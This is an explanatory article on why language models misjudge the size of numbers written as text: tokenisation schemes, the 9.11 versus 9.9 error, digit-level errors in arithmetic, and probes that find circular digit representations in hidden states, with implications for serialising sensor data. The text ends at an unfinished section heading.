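# Why language models misread the size of numbers written as text, and what this means for sensor and trajectory data

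## How a measurement becomes text and then tokens

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, but it is also used on data that did not begin as text, such as temperature logs, share prices, heart rates and the path of a car through a junction. People usually enter these numbers in the prompt as text, and the model must infer from the numerals how large each quantity is.

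The *magnitude* of a number is how large it is. 9.9 and 9.90 are written differently but have the same magnitude. *Order* refers to which of two magnitudes is larger. A digit's *place value* is the amount it adds to the magnitude because of its position, so the 1 in 10 is worth ten and the first 1 in 9.11 is worth a tenth.

### From the instrument to the prompt

Suppose a distance sensor reports a trolley's position on a rail as 9.9, 9.11 and then 10.02 metres. The trolley has moved 79 centimetres towards the sensor and then 91 centimetres away from it. If the same numerals were section numbers in a manual, they would be in ascending order. Language models have mistakenly ordered 9.9 and 9.11 this way, treating 9.11 as larger.

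The mistake cannot arise inside the sensor's software, where each reading is a binary number and a processor can find the larger of two in a single operation. It becomes possible only when a program writes the readings as a string of characters for the prompt, a step called *serialisation*. The programmer chooses the unit, the separator and the number of decimals, often without thinking about it. Many programming languages drop trailing zeros by default, so centimetre-resolution readings of 9.90 and 9.11 metres become 9.9 and 9.11.

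### From characters to vectors

Before the text reaches the model, a fixed program called the *tokeniser* cuts it into *tokens*, pieces of text that the model reads or writes as one unit. Each string in the tokeniser's vocabulary has an integer identifier, which picks out one row of a table. The model receives that row, a list of numbers called the token's *embedding*, rather than the characters (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). A toy model that works on 65 different characters has a table of 65 rows, as Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, while the table in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257.

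According to *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*, one of OpenAI's tokenisers gives the token "9" the identifier 24, the point 13 and "11" 994. The reading 9.9 therefore becomes 24, 13, 24, and the reading 9.11 becomes 24, 13, 994. The model uses an identifier only to find a row in its embedding table, so it cannot compare 994 with 24 and conclude that 11 is bigger than 9. If an engineer swapped the identifiers of "9" and "11" and also swapped their rows, the model would compute exactly the same outputs. Even if a vocabulary numbered its digits in order, the identifiers would give the model no information about that order.

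The model can therefore learn the size and order of numbers only through training, which adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network. Nothing in the table's design puts the row for "10" between those for "9" and "11". Ordinary text helps somewhat, because it contains many lists, prices and dates in which numbers follow one another, but it gives little help with rarer numbers. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often the token 153 would have to occur before a model could learn how it differs from 154.

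The vectors from the table pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, which is called *next-token prediction*. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) stress in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the penalty at each training step concerns only the next token. The way a tokeniser splits numbers therefore also determines how many digits a model writes at each step. To continue "10." with "02", a model that works in single digits must choose "0" and then "2". A model with a token for every string of up to three digits can choose "02" in one step, out of 1,110 such strings.

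Researchers use a *probe* to find out what information a hidden state or an embedding contains. They collect the vectors for many inputs, train a small predictor to recover some property of the input from the vector alone, and test it on held-out inputs. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used probes on GPT-2's embeddings for 819 numbers below 1,000 to predict each number's remainder after division. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 99.9 for division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, and −3.5 for division by 3, which is no better than guessing. After training, the rows of the embedding table therefore carry some information about the numbers, even though the token identifiers are arbitrary.

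Baeumel and colleagues point out that a probe measures whether information can be decoded, so its failure does not prove that the information is absent. A more powerful probe fails less often, but it may succeed by doing part of the calculation itself. Even when a probe can decode a property, the model may not use that property when it answers.

### Three ways of cutting up a number

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by *byte pair encoding* (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string "aaabdaaabac". The most common pair is "aa", which becomes Z and leaves "ZabdZabac". Then "ab" becomes Y and "ZY" becomes X, which reduces the original eleven tokens to five, "XdXac". The procedure compresses text well, but it treats digits like any other characters.

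Plain BPE, which has no special rule for numbers, splits them irregularly. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3 had a token for 710 but none for 711. Whether a number got its own token depended on how often it appeared in the tokeniser's training text. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Consecutive numbers could be split in different places: 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, 2251 into 225 and 1. A model with this tokeniser has to learn the place value of a piece almost case by case.

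Developers have replaced this with two regular schemes. The first gives each digit its own token, so ten digit tokens can spell any number. The second splits a run of digits into chunks of up to three, starting from the left, before BPE runs. A variant of the second starts from the right, the way people place commas in large numbers. The table shows how they all split the trolley's positions and 8302080, a seven-digit integer from Singh and Strouse that could be the trolley's position in micrometres at another moment. Spaces mark token boundaries.

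| Scheme | 9.9 | 9.11 | 10.02 | 8302080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BPE | 9 . 9 | 9 . 11 | 10 . 02 or 10 . 0 2 | irregular, for instance 830 20 80 |
| One digit per token | 9 . 9 | 9 . 1 1 | 1 0 . 0 2 | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 |
| Chunks of up to three, from the left | 9 . 9 | 9 . 11 | 10 . 02 | 830 208 0 |
| Chunks of up to three, from the right | 9 . 9 | 9 . 11 | 10 . 02 | 8 302 080 |

For short decimals the direction of chunking makes no difference. For the long integer it decides what each piece is worth. From the left, the value is

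830 × 10⁴ + 208 × 10¹ + 0 × 10⁰.

Adding one digit at the end, to make 83020801, changes the values of the same first two pieces to 830 × 10⁵ and 208 × 10². When the digits are chunked from the right, the multipliers are always 1, a thousand, a million and so on, whatever the length of the number. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a large open model, gives this fixed place value as the reason for chunking from the right.

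Even with fixed multipliers, a piece such as "123" may stand for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000, as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes. Only its position in the sequence determines which. Because a hidden state cannot draw on later tokens, the one for "8" at the start of 8302080 cannot reflect how many digits follow. Under every scheme in the table, the full magnitude can be present in the hidden states only from the end of the number onwards.

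Tokenizing numbers digit by digit has a small advantage here, because the number of tokens gives a clue to the number's size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 9 to 10, or from 99 to 100, adds one token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. In Llama 3, which groups digits into chunks, each of these four numbers is one token. When the trolley moves from 9.11 to 10.02 on its rail, the integer part therefore grows from one token to two in the first group of models but stays at one in Llama 3.

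### Which models use which scheme

Anyone can inspect an open model's vocabulary. Baeumel and colleagues did so in 2026 and found single-digit tokens in Mistral, Google's Gemma up to version 3 and Alibaba's Qwen up to 2.5, and multi-digit tokens in Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Their multi-digit class also includes older plain-BPE models such as GPT-2. At least two newer releases follow the same pattern as their predecessors. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3 splits numbers almost entirely into single characters, and Olmo 3 splits them mainly into groups of three digits, with the decimal point as a separate token. Other families have switched from single-digit to multi-digit tokens, as Llama did between its second and third versions and Phi between its third and fourth.

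Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o groups digits from the left, and GPT-5 kept its vocabulary. Willison (2026) relays an experiment in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 returned identical token counts on all 31 test files. These models very probably share a tokeniser, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Anthropic does not publish its tokeniser. Buckley (2024) asked a Claude 3 model to copy "1000" and cut the answer off after two tokens. After an unexplained first token, the model had produced "1", which fits chunking from the right; chunking from the left would have given "100". Anthropic changed the tokeniser with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, though the blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) measured no change in the token counts for digits. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, found that the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 fit groups of three. But such counts are the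 same in either direction; seven digits, for example, make three chunks from either end. Chunking from the right is therefore only the best guess for current Claude models. The evidence for Google's Gemini is older, with Buckley classing Gemini 1.5 Pro as chunking from the left.

### Why unpadded decimals are awkward

With a chunking tokeniser, 9.9 and 9.11 share their first two tokens and differ in the third, "9" against "11". The 9 counts tenths and the 11 counts hundredths, so the model has to account for the length of each piece before comparing them. If both readings are written to two decimals, they end in "90" and "11", which both count hundredths, so the larger piece belongs to the larger number. All values in the study of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 were written with exactly three decimals, which has the same effect: 9.900, 9.110 and 10.020 end in 900, 110 and 020 thousandths.

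A single-digit tokeniser needs this less, because the first digit after the point is always the tenths, so comparing the tenths digits of 9.9 and 9.11 gives the right answer. Its difficulty is before the point, where the first digit of 9.9 is in the units place and the first digit of 10.02 is in the tens place. A leading zero (09.90) would line them up. If a single-digit model also ranks 9.11 above 9.9, the token "11" cannot be the reason, because the model never receives it.

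For longer fractions, the better chunking direction is reversed. *Benford's Curse* (2025) shows how a multi-digit tokeniser cuts 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828 and 1 before the decimal point and 828, 459 and 045 after it. After the point, chunking from the left keeps place values aligned, because the first chunk always begins at the tenths. A rule that chunks every run of digits from the right would cut .1234 into 1 and 234 but .12345 into 12 and 345, so the place value of each chunk would change with the sensor's precision.

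Removing the decimal point does not always help either. In centimetres, the trolley's positions are 990, 911 and 1002. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1002 into 100 and 2, so the largest of the three numbers has the smallest first token. Anyone serialising the data needs to know how the tokeniser splits digits to foresee this.

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Many explanations of why models misjudge numbers assume that tokenisation prevents the model from representing magnitude at all. Dutulescu and colleagues come close to this claim, arguing that models learn number embeddings independently of the values and that this representation "is insufficient for capturing basic magnitude relationships". A weaker claim is that models do learn magnitude, but imprecisely, and use it unreliably. Ni's (2026) survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, contains support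 for both claims. It describes frequency-driven merging as "mathematically destructive" for numbers, but also reports that magnitude can be partly decoded from the deeper hidden states, though it is not cleanly present in the embeddings.

Cutting a numeral into tokens destroys no information, which rules out one version of the strong claim without any experiment. The pieces, in order, spell the original string, and the sum of pieces times powers of ten given above recovers the value exactly. If a model doesn't represent magnitude, the reason must be that training did not lead it to compute something like that sum, perhaps because irregular pieces made the sum too hard to learn or because the training penalty did too little to encourage learning it.

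Experiments can test this because the two claims lead to different predictions. If the strong claim is right, probes should find no trace of a number's size in the hidden states beyond what the numeral's length and first digits reveal, and better formatting or further training should do little for tasks that depend on size. Models would then need to receive the value directly, through a number-aware encoding. If the weaker claim is right, probes should recover approximate values, errors should be concentrated where two numbers are close or their tokens don't line up, and padding or training on the task should remove many of those errors. The answer may differ between a short decimal in a question and ten thousand sensor readings in a row.

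## Errors in arithmetic and comparison

If the way a tokeniser splits a number causes a model's errors, then splitting the same number differently should change the model's answers. Singh and Strouse tested this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores are out of date, but the experiment is still the cleanest test of splitting because it changes very little else.

### Addition with and without commas

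Both models had a tokeniser that grouped digits in threes from the left. Nobody outside OpenAI could change it, and the models accepted only text, not tokens, but writing a number with commas changed the grouping. No token in the vocabulary combined digits with a comma, so the tokeniser split the number at each comma, which grouped the digits in threes from the right. The table shows the chunks for 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536.

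| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First addend | 830 208 0 | 8 , 302 , 080 |
| Second addend | 352 945 6 | 3 , 529 , 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 , 831 , 536 |

When 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 are written with commas, each chunk of their total, 11,831,536, is the sum of the matching chunks: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Without commas, the first chunks add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the middle chunks (208 + 945 = 1153) makes this 1183. Because a token holds at most three digits, the model must write 118 as the first token and move the leftover 3 to the second. The second token, 315, therefore combines that 3 with the first two digits of the 153 left in the middle column.

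Singh and Strouse gave each model 90 random addition problems, ten for every combination of addend lengths from seven to nine digits, so that each addend filled three tokens. Eight solved examples in the same format preceded each problem. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. More examples did not make up for the poor split into tokens without commas, as going from one example to eight raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 68.5% to 75.6%.

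The benefit of commas seems to come from how they split the number, rather than from their familiarity or the extra tokens they add. People often write large numbers with commas, so the format could be more familiar from the training text. But GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, points, dollar signs or hash marks, even though people rarely write numbers like 8#302#080. Commas also add tokens, and a model does a little more computing with every token it reads or writes. To test whether this explained the gain, Singh and Strouse put separators at the left-aligned positions (830,208,0), which gives the same number of tokens as 8,302,080. In another version, they added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the gain, and the misplaced separators often made things worse, sometimes because the model "corrected" the number by adding zeros at the end.

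The pattern of errors suggests that the misaligned chunks cause them. In a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas when the answer had as many digits as one of the addends. On the 400 problems where the answer was longer than both addends, as in the worked example, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Apart from a handful of answers with the wrong length or format, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 3 just after the first token. The model got the fourth digit right about as often as it would have by guessing at random among ten digits.

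Singh and Strouse did not identify the computation inside the model that produces this pattern. They checked whether these problems were harder in the usual sense, and found no relation between accuracy and the number of carries. Nearly all the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where a carry from the next token arrives.

When the examples showed GPT-3.5 how to copy out the problem with commas before solving it, the model did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could convert one format into the other, but it did not do so unless it wrote the conversion down. These results fit the weaker claim about tokenisation better than the strong one, since they suggest that the way the tokeniser split the numbers made the calculation harder without hiding the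 quantities.

The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was much weaker in the GPT-4 of June 2023, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. They guess that larger models are better at compensating for an awkward split of a number into tokens.

Single-digit tokens would avoid the misalignment altogether. Singh and Strouse suggested training the same model several times with different number tokenisers, which they could not afford to do at scale. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Number Cookbook* with small models, each trained on only one arithmetic task. They aligned the chunks correctly, so misalignment could not affect the results. At 0.9 billion parameters, the single-digit model still did best on integer addition, decimal addition and multiplication, and the model with three-digit tokens did poorly. At 3 billion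 parameters, two-digit tokens caught up on integer addition, but three-digit tokens remained behind. Large tokens therefore make arithmetic harder to learn even when they are aligned. A model with single-digit tokens has to learn the sums of 100 pairs of tokens, while a model with three-digit tokens has to learn a million.

### Accuracy falls with length

The *Number Cookbook* benchmark, by Yang and colleagues, combines 17 tasks from the Chinese primary and secondary school curriculum with four ways of writing a number: integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The tasks include arithmetic, picking the larger of two numbers, finding a given digit and converting between notations. Yang and colleagues left out combinations that make no sense or are too complex, which leaves 41. For each task and number length, they generated 1,000 questions and told the models to give only the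 answer, without working or tools. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

GPT-4o, in its version of August 2024, lost accuracy quickly as the numbers got longer:

| Number of digits | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–14 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding integers | nearly 100% | 80% | about 40% | 15% |
| Adding decimals | 90% | 60% | 15% | under 5% |

Part of the gap between the rows arises because a decimal's length in the benchmark is the length of its longer part, so an "eight-digit" decimal can have eight digits on each side of the point. But decimals also bring back the difficulty seen with 9.9 and 9.11. In 93.81 + 9.976, one of the benchmark's examples, a tokeniser that chunks from the left turns the fractional parts into "81" and "976", but the first is in hundredths and the second in thousandths.

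Splitting cannot explain the whole decline, because models with single-digit tokens show it too. Qwen2-7B, which has such a tokeniser, added integers correctly in 93%, 70%, 23% and 3% of cases across the same four ranges. Writing the leftmost digit of a sum first is less of an obstacle than it may seem, even though carries come from the right. Yang and colleagues point out that the next column to the right usually determines whether there is a carry. There is one if its digits add up to 10 or more, and none if they add up to 8 or less. The model needs to check further columns only if the digits add up to exactly 9.

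The models seem to lack a reliable way to find their place in a long number. When asked for the digit at a given position in the longest integers, GPT-4o was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models seem to have a similar problem when comparing numbers. They did better on the "hard" version of the task, where the two numbers have the same length and share their first digits, so a person has to read further to find the difference, than on the ordinary version, where the lengths often differ. Yang and colleagues suspect that models compare digit by digit and make poor use of length, which would make numbers of equal length easier to compare because their digits already line up.

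Familiarity with the task also affects accuracy. The models that did well on ordinary sums, including GPT-4o, averaged below 20% on fractions and scientific notation, even for the shortest numbers. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the tasks, it improved on many of them with the same tokeniser.

### 9.11 and 9.9

The best-known example of language models misjudging numbers is the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni blames the tokeniser, arguing that the model wrongly compares the last tokens, "11" and "9". Ni describes this as a comparison of token identifiers, whose order has no meaning. A more sensible version of the idea is that the model has learned from ordinary text that 11 is more than 9, and applies this even though the "11" here counts hundredths and the "9" counts tenths.

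A rival explanation is that the model treats the numerals as something other than decimals, such as version numbers or dates. Version 9.11 of a program comes out after version 9.9. As a date, 9.11 is either 11 September or 9 November, both of which fall after 9.9 (9 September). Training text is full of version numbers, section numbers and dates, so it contains many cases where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

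If the token "11" causes the mistake, a model with single-digit tokens should not make it. If the model has instead picked the wrong reading of the numbers, the tokeniser should matter little and the surrounding text should matter a lot. Qwen2.5-7B has single-digit tokens, and *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows it making the mistake when comparing 9.11 and 9.8 step by step. It correctly noted that the whole parts were equal, then wrote that .11 was greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This is a single answer, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice, but the answer shows that the mistake can occur without the token "11".

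The prompt's wording also seems to matter. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates the hypothesis that the same mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the prompt's format. It compares the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" with the same question after a "Q:". The numerals have the same tokens in both prompts, so how the numerals are split into tokens can't explain a difference between the results.

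On this evidence, splitting may contribute, but it is not the main cause. This does not prove that the model was treating the numbers as software versions. The rule Qwen2.5 wrote out treats the digits after the point as a whole number, which gives the same order as version numbering, but a model could have learned that rule anywhere. Padding both numbers to two decimals is a good remedy because 9.90 is then larger than 9.11 whether they are compared as decimals, as version numbers or token by token. For the same reason, padding cannot show which kind of comparison caused the error.

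Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 still compared 9.11 and 9.9 incorrectly, and suggested tokenisation as a possible reason. Ni's survey of August 2026 still lists the error among those of state-of-the-art models. But o1, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and models do much better on broader tests. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that the models they tested compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. The models made mistakes only when the notation was mixed, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, where GPT-4.1 scored 94% and the small open models scored between 50% and 70%.

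Yuchi and colleagues tested several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. Both results can hold if the perfect score came from pairs like Yuchi and colleagues' example of 570 and 580, which have the same number of digits. Longer decimals were a problem for small models in 2024. In Number Cookbook, Llama-3.1-8B returned the larger of two decimals correctly only 70% of the time in the shortest range, and 88% after five examples. Some of those failures may be copying errors, since the benchmark requires every digit. Together, the results indicate that even small models no longer have a general inability to compare short numbers. A narrower failure on decimals of unequal length lasted longest, but frontier models have largely overcome that too.

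Units bring some of the difficulty back. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The study measures how close a pair is by the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities. Here that is

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04,

where the last two terms convert centimetres and metres to a common scale. The minus sign means that the second quantity is larger, and the small value means that the two are close. The models answered well when this logarithm was far from zero in either direction, and their accuracy dropped sharply as it approached zero. Mixing metric and imperial units made the questions harder still.

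When two metric lengths differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, their true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer. Which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit. The model seems to weigh the cues against each other instead of converting both lengths to metres. Mixing units in a prompt therefore risks errors that using a single unit would avoid.

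### Numbers that are spelled alike

A model can compare two numbers correctly and still represent them oddly. To study how models represent numbers, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used a method from psychology in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* They asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took about a million questions per model. They didn't define "similar", so the ratings show which kind of similarity each model uses by default.

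Marjieh and colleagues compared the ratings with two distances. One concerns spelling. It counts how many digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other, so 100 and 200 are one step apart. The other concerns size:

distance = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

For positive numbers, this distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. (Marjieh and colleagues add a tiny constant so that zero has a logarithm.) The distance between 100 and 200 is 0.5, but the distance between 900 and 1,000 is only 0.1. This is consistent with how people find equal differences harder to notice between large numbers.

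Averaged over the six models, distance in size alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, and distance in spelling added about 12 percentage points, bringing the total to 73%. Marjieh and colleagues then labelled the numbers as integers, written int(331), or as strings of characters, written str(331). The integer label reduced spelling's contribution to about 8 points, while the string label raised it to about 21.

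Splitting numbers into several tokens cannot explain this result, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 encode each integer from 0 to 999 as a single token. These tokens don't show that 331 and 231 share their last two digits, so the models must have learned this from text. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of tokenisation, in which giving a number its own token would stop its digits from affecting the model's output.

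To test whether the mixture does any harm, Marjieh and colleagues used a practical scenario. A chemist needs a compound at a concentration that is unavailable and has to pick the more similar of two test tubes. In one case, the chemist needs 331 parts per million and can have 231 or 357.

| Option | Difference from 331 | Distance in size | Digits to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 100 | 0.30 | 1 |
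| 357 | 26 | 0.07 | 2 |

For a target of 331, the right choice is 357 because it is closer in value, but 231 looks more like the target. In every triplet, the wrong option is the target with its first digit lowered by one, and the right option keeps the first digit and changes the others. With five digits, the similarity in spelling is more misleading. For a target of 25337, the wrong option 15337 differs in one digit and the right option 26886 differs in four.

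Across roughly 6,500 triplets with three digits, each in both orders, Llama-3.1-8b picked the wrong tube 36.86% of the time and Llama-3.1-70b 11.38%. GPT-4o was wrong 0.02% of the time, or two or three errors in about 13,000 choices. With five digits, the rates rose to 47.03%, 19.04% and 0.41%, which put the smallest model close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The similarity ratings do not predict these error rates. Spelling alone accounted for about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70b's, but GPT-4o made almost no mistakes with the test tubes. Spelling apparently did not affect its answers once the question made clear that size mattered. A model that rates 331 and 231 as similar when given no reason for the comparison may still judge their sizes correctly.

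An *embedding model* gets no such chance to work out what the question is about. It turns a whole text into a single vector, and search systems use the similarity between vectors to find related texts. (Here, "embedding" means the vector for the whole text, not the row for a token.) *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, September 2026) tested 24 of these models on measurements such as "2.5 meters" to see whether closer quantities received more similar vectors. In two of the most downloaded models, the vector for 2.5 metres was more similar to the one for 7.5 metres than to the one for 3 metres. The same happened with kilograms, litres and seconds.

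Across all the scales and units tested, the models ranked 68% of the pairs correctly on average, and the best reached 75%. Guessing would give 50%. Newer and larger models were not clearly better. Opitz and Michail also took 100 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and compared the similarity of their vectors with the similarity of their spelling and of their values. In 19 of the 24 models, vector similarity followed spelling more closely than value.

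Opitz and Michail trained a probe to weight the components of the vectors differently, in case the vectors contain the sizes and the usual similarity formula blurs them. The gain was small. They suspect the cause is the training, which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart but gives the model little reason to arrange quantities by size. They also concede that a search often needs similarity of spelling, for instance with version numbers, dates or product codes. The result does not carry over to chat models, which have a different training objective and can take the question into account. It does mean that someone searching a log for readings near 2.5 metres should filter by value rather than rely on an embedding model to find them.

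### What reasoning and code repair

The tests on which models score lowest usually require an immediate answer. A model allowed to write out its working can split a long sum into short steps, and each intermediate result becomes part of the text it reads next. It can also first rewrite a number in a more convenient form, as GPT-3.5 did with commas.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow a short program line by line, writing down the value of every variable as it went. The model then added five- and six-digit decimals without error, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 78% and 66% right. It correctly found the remainder after dividing six-digit integers 67% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. But each answer took about 17 times as long as a direct one, and adding seven-digit decimals needed more than the 2,000 tokens the experiment allowed.

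The best figures for more recent models come from Ni, who ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook's tasks in 2026 and scored shorter and longer numbers separately. Only Gemini 3 has results for two amounts of reasoning. The table shows the share of answers with every digit correct.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
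| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

These averages cover everything from simple comparison to fractions and remainders, so they reveal little about any one task, but they do show that length was still a problem for frontier models in 2026. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 gained more than 21 points on the longer numbers, using 6,247 tokens per question instead of 293. On the shorter numbers, extra reasoning lowered its score by six points, which Ni attributes to overthinking. The model may have done some working even at the minimal setting, where its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, far more than it takes to write a number, compared with 38 at the high setting.

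Ni's results also suggest that skill with numbers is not a single ability. GPT-5.4 came last on these isolated tasks but led on a second benchmark, in which the numbers appear inside longer passages or lists. On one set of questions about lists of numbers, it scored 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. This second kind of test more closely resembles working with a column of sensor readings.

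More reasoning steps don't fix an error if the model reasons from a false rule, as Qwen2.5 did when it explained why .11 is greater than .8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* uses that example to argue for giving models tools, and trains a version of Qwen2.5 to call a search engine or run code when it needs to.

Code is the more complete remedy for arithmetic errors. The model writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result. The interpreter converts "9.11" and "9.9" into binary numbers before comparing them, so neither the tokeniser nor any memory of version numbers can affect the outcome. It also adds two 20-digit integers as reliably as it adds 2 and 3. Code eliminates the failures in this kind of calculation, and Ni recommends it as the default in finance, engineering and medicine.

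A model that writes a program to do the arithmetic still has to choose the right calculation, keep track of the units and copy the numbers into the program. The interpreter will sort a trolley's positions correctly, but if the model typed 9.1 where the log had 9.11, the sorted list will contain a wrong position.

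## How models represent the digits of a number

The mistakes models make in addition are a clue to how they store numbers. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The first two answers are off by 200 and 10, but each has only one wrong digit.

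Levy and Geva tested whether language models store each number as a single, slightly noisy amount, in which case their wrong answers would cluster around the right one. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Slight noise could also cause a one-digit error, such as 834 for 833, but the wrong digit was often not the last one. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, although it made too few mistakes to study until the sums had 15 numbers.

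Llama's comparisons also did not become consistently more accurate as the difference between the numbers grew. Levy and Geva gave it pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171, and asked which was larger. The model was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it represented numbers as noisy amounts, pairs that differ in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest.

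As with the similarity ratings, the tokeniser does not explain this pattern. Llama 3 writes 833 as one token, so it does not generate the middle 3 in a separate step that could go wrong.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva looked for the digits in the hidden states with a *circular probe*, which assigns each digit a point on a circle:

circle(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Here t is the digit and b is the base. In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle. The probe is a two-row matrix that maps a hidden state to a point in a plane, and training adjusts the matrix to bring these points as close as possible to the correct positions on the circle. To read a digit from a new hidden state, one takes the angle of its point in radians, multiplies it by b/2π and rounds. Each digit position has its own probe, so reading 833 takes three probes, which should give angles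 of 288, 108 and 108 degrees.

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others, using the hidden state of each number's last token. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits with an accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy stayed below 0.2 in most other bases. The two models split numbers into tokens differently but represent them in much the same way. Without any training on number words, the probes also decoded "zero" to "fifty" in Llama with 68.6% accuracy at the best layer.

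Reading the whole value directly from one circle with 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time. The test is very strict because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a probe that placed every number to within ten would still almost always fail. The result shows that no single circle holds the exact value, but the model could still represent the approximate value. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had argued that it does in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, using linear probes. Levy and Geva agree that the readings of such probes follow the true values closely, though they are rarely exact. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read a number's logarithm.

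Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the circles. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the hidden state along the two directions that the probe for the tens digit had found. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, five digits away, so the 7 should become a 2 and the model should answer 325. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

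| Digit edited | Exactly the intended answer | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" means roughly that the edited digit was off by no more than one. Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer 0.1% of the time, and a similar edit along a straight line of values did so less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but most edits missed their exact target, even though Levy and Geva amplified them as far as they could before the model stopped answering with numbers. They suggest the model may also hold the number in other forms, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere in the model before layer 3.

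### A line and four circles

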